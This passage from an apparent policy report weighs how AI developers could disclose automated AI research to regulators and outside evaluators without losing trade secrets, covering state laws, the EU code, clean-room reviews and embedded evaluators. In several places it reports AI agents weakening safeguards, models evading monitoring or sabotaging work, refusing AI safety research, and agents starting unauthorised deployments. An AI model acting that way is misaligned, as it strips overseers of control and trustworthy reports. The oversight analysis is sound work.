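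The redaction rule doesn't mention the confidential summaries, but this gives the regulator little advantage. A company that writes its own summary can leave a fact out without having to explain a redaction or keep the original passage. CalMatters (2025) reported that incident reports may also omit whatever companies characterise as trade secrets, even in the versions shared with lawmakers.

### New York and Illinois

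The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* borrows much of California's wording. Companies will send their summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has long experience with confidential business records because it supervises banks and insurers. Companies need the office's agreement to report less often than every three months.

The office may share the summaries with other government bodies, and the Act allows but doesn't require it to consider the risk to trade secrets when it does. The Act also exempts internal-use reports from public-records requests, but the exemption mistakenly cites section 1421 instead of section 1422, which contains the duty to send the summaries. Someone requesting the records might try to exploit this error, although New York's general records law also protects trade secrets.

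New York's office, unlike California's, can consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could probably use this power to make developers report how much of their research compute AI agents use, without a new law.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 under SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. A version of the bill from before final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gave the auditor unredacted versions of everything the company had published under the law, but let the company make the auditor work on its premises and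 forbid note-taking or copying.

In Illinois, the company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and send the same copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. According to DLA Piper (2026), the law does not explicitly give any state body a right to the unredacted report. The private auditor, which the company chooses and pays, can therefore see more than the officials who enforce the law.

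### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but signing it is a simple way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

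A signatory gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of these models by the time it puts the model on the market. The signatory must generally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. The office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove commercial secrets. This division between what the regulator and the public receive is sensible, and the American state laws don't make it.

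The code also covers automated research more directly than the American laws do. Companies must report how they have used a model, including to develop other models, and the code lists automating AI research among the capabilities they should consider. But companies have to report only on models they release. If Calder spent a year using Calder-6 to build Calder-7 and sold only Calder-7, it would have to report on Calder-7 alone, and that report would come after the research was over.

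| Channel | Recipient | Timing | Who can see what the company removed | Would it reveal automated research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Nobody by explicit right | Only if the company treats it as a catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Nobody by explicit right | The same, unless the office adds requirements |
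| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency management agency | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts, with a yearly audit from 2028 | The auditor | The same, though an audit might find more |
| EU code of practice | The Commission's AI Office | At release, then usually every six months for the most capable models | The AI Office | Yes, but only for models on the market |

### What Calder would have to report

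All three state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Faster research isn't on this list, so a company that hands most of its research to agents has something to report only if its own assessment connects the change to one of these dangers.

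Calder could probably satisfy California by reporting, in two sentences, that it had assessed whether Calder-6 might evade control during internal use and judged the risk low because staff review the agents' work. An official reading this wouldn't learn that 5,000 agents work there at any hour, that one of them devised the new data order, or that the review took ten minutes. A vague statement like this probably wouldn't break the law, though a materially false one would unless Calder had made it reasonably and in good faith. The maximum fine of $1 million is also a weak deterrent, since it is 0.2% of the revenue at which these duties start to apply.

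Because of the compute threshold, Calder might not have to send even those two sentences. The duty to send summaries applies to the internal use of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. If Calder-6 had taken 8 × 10²⁵, Calder would not have to send California a summary of the risks from using it internally, however much research the model did.

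The gap will widen as methods improve. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a model that needs about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations a year from now could match one that needs 10²⁶ today. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions. Its first report could recommend a lower threshold, or one that depends on what a model can do.

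A state may learn more from incident reports than from the summaries. California requires them within 15 days of discovery, and New York and Illinois within 72 hours. The state's form must ask whether the incident involved internal use. Reportable incidents include those where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The two OpenAI agents that weakened safeguards in October might not meet this definition, since weakening a safeguard isn't always deception. So a state is most likely to hear about an unreleased research agent after something has gone badly wrong.

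### Filings like those of public companies

ARI's blueprint, published in August 2026, would replace a summary in the company's own words with required measurements. It copies two forms that American public companies file with the SEC, the quarterly Form 10-Q and Form 8-K, which announces important events, usually within four business days. Each covered developer would report every quarter on how far it had automated its research, and report any material change within four business days of discovering it. The scheme covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

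The filings describe the company's research as a whole, so once Calder had trained a model above the threshold, it could not avoid filing by using a smaller model for its research.

The four-day filing matters because quarterly reports can be slow. The largest public companies have 40 days after the end of a quarter to file a 10-Q. ARI leaves its deadlines to the regulator. If the regulator also allowed 40 days, a change on the first day of a quarter could take about 130 days to appear in a filing, and Calder might have finished training Calder-7 by then.

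Suppose the share of research compute that Calder's agents use on their own experiments rises from 12% to 19% in a month. Calder must file within four days if the change is material, and Calder would make that judgement first. A company approaching a legal cap of 20% would have a reason to call the rise immaterial. A fixed trigger, such as any rise of five percentage points since the last filing, would leave less room for argument.

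ARI proposes that the regulator keep the filings confidential, with security that matches their sensitivity, and rely on Freedom of Information Act exemptions to protect trade secrets. Companies would publish summaries for only one of the four categories of disclosure, covering safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers the least commercially sensitive and the most useful to the public. Calder would publish a summary of how often people review its agents' work, but would report the amount of compute its agents use on training methods only to the regulator. The government would also publish periodic reports with combined figures for the industry.

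The comparison with securities law is imperfect because SEC filings are public. Analysts, journalists and investors betting against a company search them for mistakes, and shareholders can sue over false statements. Under ARI's proposal, only the regulator would read most filings, so it would have to check them itself. ARI therefore proposes requiring developers to keep the underlying records, which the regulator or an accredited private examiner could inspect if a filing looked wrong. Companies would face penalties for knowingly making false statements or failing to keep records, but not for correcting honest mistakes or reporting unfavorable facts.

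That last protection would help less under a cap on agents' compute, because a truthful report of a breach would still be evidence of a violation.

ARI's proposal was still being debated in October, when *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered it. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with AI developers. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* also recommends that Congress legislate transparency about the risks of automated research. It also proposes giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. Whichever office reads the filings needs staff who understand training runs, or it could miss an important change that a company had reported accurately.

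### Proposals in Congress

US federal law does not require such reports. In September, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on a Senate measure under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three larger proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

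Under any of these bills, the Trade Secrets Act and Exemption 4 would protect the regulator's files unless Congress wrote different rules. The bills differ in how the regulator would get company secrets. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so officials might hold details of a model before its launch, when they are worth most to a rival. In exchange, the company would get permission to sell, a kind of bargain the Supreme Court accepted in *Monsanto*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could read sensitive records without taking copies away. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator might need less detailed evidence.

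None of the three would override stronger state laws. A company might therefore have to file with a federal regulator and three states, each with its own security and rules for sharing. This does little harm while the filings contain almost nothing of value. If they included detailed research records, Congress would have a good reason to let one secure filing satisfy every state.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

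The state laws leave redactions to the company, which has the most to gain from them. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), published in September 2025 when several of these laws were still bills, points out that almost any valuable information a company keeps private can count as a trade secret, including the mere fact that the company is pursuing or has achieved a capability. Calder could therefore argue that how far it has automated its research is itself a trade secret.

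Some of the resulting redactions would be legitimate but still leave a report useless. Hattingh gives the example of a new, efficient safety test that a rival could reproduce from its basic premise. The company could lawfully remove the whole description, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test worked. Other redactions would be dubious. Usually only a court settles whether something is a trade secret, so a company can hide an embarrassing fact by claiming it is one and expect nobody to challenge the claim.

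The final laws give officials less access to unredacted safety frameworks than the drafts Hattingh reviewed. New York's draft let the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division ask for the unredacted framework, and the Illinois draft gave its Attorney General a similar right. New York's amended Act only requires the company to keep the unredacted text for five years. Under the Illinois law, officials receive the redacted audit report. New York's office could still use its rule-making power to ask for full frameworks, and the Act mentions that it may consider doing so.

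Hattingh proposes letting the state contest redactions. The company would send each redaction to the Attorney General and explain the reasons for it. If the Attorney General disagreed, the company could defend the redaction or suggest another way to convey the information, and would then publish the revised document. Legislators could choose whether the company or the state had to prove its case, and whether review was automatic or optional.

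Under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, a company that wants to keep a hazardous chemical's identity from the public must give it to the Environmental Protection Agency and justify the secrecy. Anyone can petition the agency to review the claim of secrecy. The Act set a penalty of $25,000 for a frivolous claim, which would be too small to deter a frontier AI developer, so an AI law would need a much larger fine.

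Oregon's thousands of trade-secret claims suggest that reviewing every redaction would overwhelm a small office, but the office could check a sample. Suppose Calder makes 200 redactions in a year and 40 are unjustified. An official who examined ten at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one bad claim. The SEC also relies on the threat of review. Since 2019, companies have not needed its permission to black out confidential terms in many of the contracts they file, but its staff can demand the full text and the company's reasons. Sampling works best when bad claims are easy to recognise. Settling disputed claims takes evidence and argument, and Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to do it.

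Reviewing redactions can't make a report informative if the missing information is a genuine trade secret. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and a strict reviewer might have approved many of those cuts. Hattingh's other proposal is meant to address such cases by barring companies from using trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or a company's plans for managing them. Companies could still redact that information on other grounds, such as national security. Hattingh also wants the first AI laws to include this exception, because companies that came to expect absolute secrecy would have a stronger claim for compensation later.

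Publishing research methods seems the wrong remedy. Rivals could read the disclosure too, and a regulator can enforce a rule on automated research without telling the public how Calder orders its training data. Giving the regulator an unredacted copy, as the European code does, would avoid this problem but create another file that could be stolen. A legislature could reduce that risk by letting officials read the full text on the company's premises instead of taking a copy.

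Neither remedy would help much with the internal-use summaries, which have no redactions to contest. A regulator that wants to know how much research Calder's agents do has to ask for the number.

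## Can outside reviewers see the secrets and publish only their conclusions?

Once Calder reports a number, someone has to check it against the company's records, preferably without taking copies away. In a clean-room review, an inspector examines secret material in a controlled place and may take out only agreed conclusions. Courts, merging companies and the British government have all used such reviews, and frontier developers have begun to admit outside evaluators on similar terms.

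### Courts, mergers and Huawei's code

When one software company accuses another of infringing its patents, it usually can't prove its case without reading the other's source code. The federal court for northern California, which hears many of Silicon Valley's disputes, publishes a model order for these cases. The owner puts the code on a computer with no internet connection in a secure room, often at its lawyers' office. The other side's outside lawyers and experts can read and search the code there but can't copy it to any device. They may ask for printouts of short passages they need for court papers. The owner learns each expert's name and work history in advance and can object, and a judge then decides. The owner may watch the readers, but only to make sure they aren't copying anything.

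The experts still remember what they read. The model order therefore includes a clause barring anyone who has read a rival's technical secrets from helping to write patents in the same field until two years after the case ends. The appeals court for patent cases approved of such bars in 2010, quoting an earlier court's remark that people find it very difficult to "selectively suppress information once learned".

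Reviews like this can settle a public question. In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey defendants accused of drunk driving challenged the state's breath-testing machine, and experts for both sides read its source code. The review found an error that could distort the result when a driver gave a third breath sample. The state's supreme court described the error in its ruling and ordered a fix, but otherwise upheld the machine's use.

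Outside reviews can also go wrong when the owner of the secret controls the system reviewers use. In November 2024, lawyers for The New York Times told a federal court that OpenAI engineers had erased search results from a virtual machine the company had set up for the newspaper's experts to examine OpenAI's training data. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their original names and folders, and the lawyers said a week of work was lost. They saw no sign that the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI disputed their account.

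Merging companies use clean rooms because antitrust law treats them as competitors until the deal closes. They can't simply show each other their prices and customer lists, but they need to estimate what the merger would save. They appoint a clean team, typically outside consultants and staff with no role in pricing or sales, to study both companies' data. Lawyers check the team's report before it goes to executives, who get totals and averages. This works partly because both companies want an accurate estimate, so neither has much reason to hide files from the team. Calder would have a reason to hide files if its agents had exceeded a legal cap on compute.

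The closest precedent for inspecting a reluctant company's technology is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which opened in Banbury, England, in 2010. Britain's telephone networks used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and the government wanted to know whether it was safe. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff of about forty, who held British security clearances and examined its source code. After a parliamentary committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect checking itself, the government set up an oversight board chaired by the head of its cybersecurity agency. The board published annual reports, and outside auditors checked whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

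The centre found many defects. In 2019 the board reported that the software for one mobile base station contained 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, so engineers fixing a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others. British officials attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. The board said it could give only limited assurance that the risks were manageable in the long term.

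The centre could not establish that the code it was reading was the code running in British networks. Engineers build source code into a running program, and if the build process is repeatable, an inspector can build the code independently and compare the result with the program on the network. Huawei's process was too disorderly for that, so in 2019, nine years after the centre opened, the board still could not be confident that the centre had examined the right code. An evaluator who reads Calder's training code or agent logs has the same problem, because reading the files can't prove that they are complete and genuine.

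Someone also has to decide what information may leave a clean room. A judge decides in a lawsuit, and lawyers decide in a merger. In Britain, a board chaired by a government official wrote the public report. In AI, the developer has usually decided, although developers have lost some of this power since 2025.

### From a veto to redactions

METR's August 2025 report on its evaluation of GPT-5 carried a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text. A company with that power can block a whole report, while one that can only redact can remove particular facts but can't stop the evaluator from publishing the rest.

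METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025. The report argued that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models sabotaging the company's work or anyone else's. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions and supplied more evidence when METR asked. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. METR found the redactions justified on balance.

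METR applied the same four tests when it reviewed a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. The table gives the results from its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

| Test | What METR asked | Result for the five redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Four passages labelled as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety |
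| Justification | Are the published reasons right? | Mostly. One of the four was commercially sensitive but held no intellectual property, and the safety label should also have mentioned operational security |
| Balance | Does the company's interest in secrecy outweigh the public's in knowing? | Yes in all five cases, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Did the missing text matter to METR's disagreements with the report? | It had little influence on METR's conclusions |

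These tests cover only text that a company wrote and then removed. Anthropic also answered METR's questions in private, and METR did not assess whether those answers belonged in the public report. Some of the answers changed METR's ratings. METR had criticised Anthropic for not explaining why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. METR withdrew the criticism after Anthropic explained privately, so readers know that the explanation satisfied METR but not what it was.

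The same gap appeared in May, when METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research. Anthropic's report contained no redactions for METR to judge, and METR did not rule on whether Anthropic should have included more of its non-public evidence (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). METR (2026) still published its view that the evidence Anthropic presented was inadequate, though it accepted the conclusion on other grounds. An evaluator without a right to publish might have had to keep that disagreement private.

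The redactions in METR's November assessment fail the last test badly, since they covered most of the key evidence. Much of the difference is due to the subject. An argument about how fast research is moving depends on training measurements and compute figures, which can help a rival, whereas an argument that a model won't sabotage its makers rests largely on tests of its behaviour, which a rival can't use to build a better model. Evaluators are therefore likely to face the heaviest redactions when they study automated research.

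### Four companies at once

In February and March 2026, METR tried a different procedure with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chains of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and the company then approved the non-public facts METR could disclose. METR used those facts in a single public report about all four companies.

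None of the companies could approve or reject the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments, but couldn't have made them hard to shut down.

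A major weakness of the terms was that any company could leave until it had approved the facts about itself, and METR would not have disclosed it. A company with alarming results has the most reason to leave, so the final list of participants includes only those willing to stay. If a fifth company had joined and dropped out, the public report would look the same.

METR acknowledged other compromises. It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies on safety. Reviewers who need to be invited back have a reason to be polite even if nobody asks them to be, and METR acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the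 companies had influenced both the design and its judgement calls.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

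Both companies were less generous in private negotiations, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which relied on two people familiar with the talks. They sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets, and they feared that evaluators working inside the company might take proprietary information to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the ideas under discussion included having laboratory employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the laboratories, said the information companies consider most valuable can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

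*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators publish until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

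In their replies, the companies concede much of the account. Anthropic still had a veto over its newest reviewers, and both companies could still remove evidence.

Having employees watch the evaluators is risky. The Californian model order lets the owner watch only for copying, and Calder's case shows why. If a Calder employee saw which project files an evaluator opened, the company would learn what the evaluator suspected and could hide similar projects. Calder's researchers might also speak less freely with a colleague in the room. Logging file access and having an independent security officer review the logs would protect the secrets with less interference.

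### Evaluators who work inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that six people from METR had begun work under Amodei's promise. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

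The six METR employees received company computers and workspace (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

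"Narrow" may mean little in practice. Most of METR's eleven-week assessment took place before the announcement, and its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The public can't judge whether the new terms are narrower until METR publishes something under them.

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which are nonprofit or research organisations that test AI models, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

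Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They are checking whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice. They can see selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and flagged incidents, and talk to staff. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may redact evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

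The attestation rule guards against rumour and misunderstanding, but it weakens one of the main advantages of working on site. If a Calder researcher mentioned over lunch that the team leader now approves agents' projects without reading them, Calder could refuse to confirm this under Apollo's terms. The evaluator would then have to find the same fact in the logs, or publish only that Calder had declined to confirm something.

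Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. This right is useful because a company that redacts the evidence for half of a report's conclusions has to expect readers to find out.

Transluce's six-week pilot, due to start in early December, is more restricted. Its staff will see a handful of models, at least one used only inside OpenAI, and selected tests and transcripts from training. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this isn't comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that exist only inside the company. The OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive the full findings.

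METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors missed, and expects to test the monitors again later. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve safety. Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work.

| Review | What the reviewers see | What the company can remove or block | What the reviewers can disclose about the limits |
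|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, early 2026 | The best internal models and private data on their use | Any non-public fact, or the company's whole participation | Redactions that METR considers highly relevant |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Nearly everything Anthropic's own risk team sees | Sensitive details, but not a report | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether a finding depended on it |
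| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential evidence, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Non-public information, and every result on internal-only models | What it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that mattered |

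As the last row shows, a review can help with safety and still be nearly useless for a rule about automated research. Such a rule mostly concerns unreleased models, and the public will learn nothing about those from Transluce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz reached the same view but welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily.

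### What reviewers carry out in their heads

METR has to keep competing companies' secrets apart within its own organisation. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed, and labels documents and chat channels accordingly. It assigns each unreleased model it receives from a company an animal codename such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it means. Only the people evaluating a model can see its output, and they work on a separate secret copy of METR's testing code.

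Many leaks come from ordinary carelessness, so METR uses mock questioning to train its staff to avoid them. Its policy warns them about calendar entries that appear on the screens outside meeting rooms, and about betting on prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. If staff readily say that METR has no access to one company's new model but decline to answer about another's, the listener may infer that METR has access to the second. METR also keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews each one. Its two security incidents this year were of a different kind, involving failures in computers connected to the internet. METR (2026) believes neither exposed anything sensitive.

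Confidentiality also limits what the public can hear from the people who know most about frontier laboratories. Under its policy, METR lets staff comment on AI companies only from public information and asks them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that a certain laboratory has nothing close to a given capability.

These precautions can't stop a reviewer from remembering an idea. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that an evaluator who works with several companies could accidentally pass on know-how. It suggests safeguards from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, document rooms and escorts. These would protect Calder's code much better than its data-ordering idea, which an evaluator could remember.

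Waiting periods are a better remedy for ideas like that. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, and federal law already makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they examined. Since most methods lose their value within months, a year's wait would be long enough for all but the rarest ideas. But METR is in California, where the law voids most agreements that stop an employee from taking another job. A company there could sue a former evaluator for revealing a secret, but it would have trouble enforcing a ban on working for a rival.

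An evaluator who never worked for a competitor and never saw two companies' secrets would be the safest for trade secrets, but would also be worse at the job. Someone who has seen only one laboratory can't tell which of its practices are unusual. METR could judge Anthropic's acceleration partly because it had measured models from other developers.

### Reviewers whom the company chooses

The company under review usually picks the reviewers, decides what they can see and can end the arrangement. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw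 from an audit.

METR has tried to limit financial conflicts of interest. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for assessments, though companies give it free model access and credits to run the models. Donations fund METR, and it promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. Other evaluators have weaker protection. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was paying Faculty and had acknowledged that evaluation shouldn't work that way.

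Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges is right that the evaluators have less authority. Bank supervisors work for the state and can demand documents and order changes, and the bank can't remove them. Embedded evaluators are much less able to stop a company from doing something, but they are better at informing the public. Bank examiners keep their reports secret, while METR published its disagreement with Anthropic's threshold judgement.

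A law could combine the two. The regulator would appoint the reviewers and pay them from a fee on all frontier developers. As in a patent case, Calder could object to a reviewer for a specific reason, such as a recent job at a rival, and an official would settle the objection. The reviewers would read Calder's files on its premises and send the regulator a short report, for example that agents used 23% of research compute against a cap of 20% and that 31 of 40 sampled approvals took less than a minute. A thief who broke into the regulator's office would find only those figures. If Calder challenged them, a second reviewer would look at the same files.

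### Conclusions that outsiders can't check

When a reviewer publishes a verdict without the evidence, readers have to trust the reviewer. People accept that from financial auditors because accounting rules are settled, auditors need a licence, and regulators inspect their work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI safety has nothing comparable. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She worries that safety standards can't develop if they have to rest on judgements that other researchers can't check for mistakes.

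METR's own work supports her. Its objections to Anthropic's staff survey were persuasive because METR published enough detail for any reader to follow them. After the November assessment, Brinsa complained that the public had received "the verdict without the evidence". METR did list what it had to leave out, so readers know where the gaps are. But METR and Anthropic were themselves unsure how to interpret much of the hidden material, so outsiders who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

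How much this matters depends on the question. Whether Anthropic has doubled its rate of progress is a matter of judgement, and several groups of experts should debate it. Whether Calder's agents used more than 20% of its compute is closer to a calculation, and two competent reviewers with the same complete records should get nearly the same answer. The Huawei board also published convincing detail without revealing Huawei's code, because a count of duplicate libraries is embarrassing but doesn't help anyone build a base station. Clean-room review therefore suits rules based on counts and records much better than rules based on an estimate of acceleration.

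### Too few people who could do it

METR's November assessment took about 27.5 weeks of one person's work. Assessing five developers that thoroughly every quarter would take 550 weeks of work a year, or about twelve full-time people. Searching for hidden projects would add about one more person per company if an inspector opened 124 project files a year at each company, as in the Calder example, and spent two days on each file.

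Protecting secrets increases the number of evaluators needed. If each of the five developers had its own team of six, as Anthropic does, and nobody could serve at two companies, there would be 30 posts. If evaluators also had to wait a year after every two years of service, filling those posts would take 45 people. For comparison, Britain needed about 40 people to examine one supplier's equipment.

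Forty-five is a small number for a government, but few people understand frontier training well enough to notice when a log looks wrong, and most of them already work for the companies. The companies also want the evaluators. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. A regulator would hire from the same pool on civil service salaries, and would ask its recruits to wait a year after leaving before taking a better-paid job.

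Reviews are also limited by how much time company staff have to prepare files, answer questions and fix access problems. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms, so that each review doesn't begin with weeks of negotiation. Reviewers can have even less time when a launch is near. Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

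## Should disclosures be classified and their readers security-cleared?

Governments already use classification and security clearances to limit who can read dangerous secrets and to punish anyone who discloses them. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) was considering whether to bring some AI researchers into this system. Classified handling would protect Calder's records better than an ordinary confidential filing. But it would also shrink the already small pool of reviewers, and it could hide a company's violations along with its methods.

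### How classification works

A 2009 presidential order sets the rules for most American classified information. The president, the vice-president and officials they authorise can classify information if they can identify the damage that disclosure would do to national security. The levels are confidential for damage, secret for serious damage and top secret for exceptionally grave damage. State officials don't have this power, so California can't classify the summaries that developers send it.

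To read a classified file, a person must pass a background investigation, sign a nondisclosure agreement and need that particular file for their work. A company needs its own clearance to store classified files, and a government agency or cleared contractor must sponsor it. The government also examines foreign ownership, which could be a problem for OpenAI and Anthropic because both have taken money from Gulf investment funds. People read the most sensitive files in rooms built to block eavesdropping, and leave their phones outside.

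Leaking national defence information can bring ten years in prison under the Espionage Act, compared with one under the Trade Secrets Act. The Espionage Act also applies to anyone, including a former examiner who now works for a rival. To use it, prosecutors would have to persuade a court that Calder's code concerned national defence.

### Can the government classify what a company invented?

The 2009 order covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. Calder paid for its own research, so an official couldn't classify its data order and forbid the company to discuss it. If Calder filed a description, the agency could probably classify its own copy and anything its analysts wrote about it. Calder's original would remain an ordinary trade secret on company computers, where staff without clearances could read it.

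Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data on designing nuclear weapons and making their fuel is classified as Restricted Data as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Courts have barely tested this rule. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had no access to classified files. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the case.

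Patent law also lets the government impose secrecy on private inventions. If a defence agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep it secret. The office can renew the order every year, and the inventor can claim compensation. In 1978 two people who had designed encryption devices without government money received secrecy orders at the NSA's request, and the government withdrew both after an outcry. These orders would seldom apply to AI research, because a laboratory that wants to hide a method doesn't apply for a patent on it.

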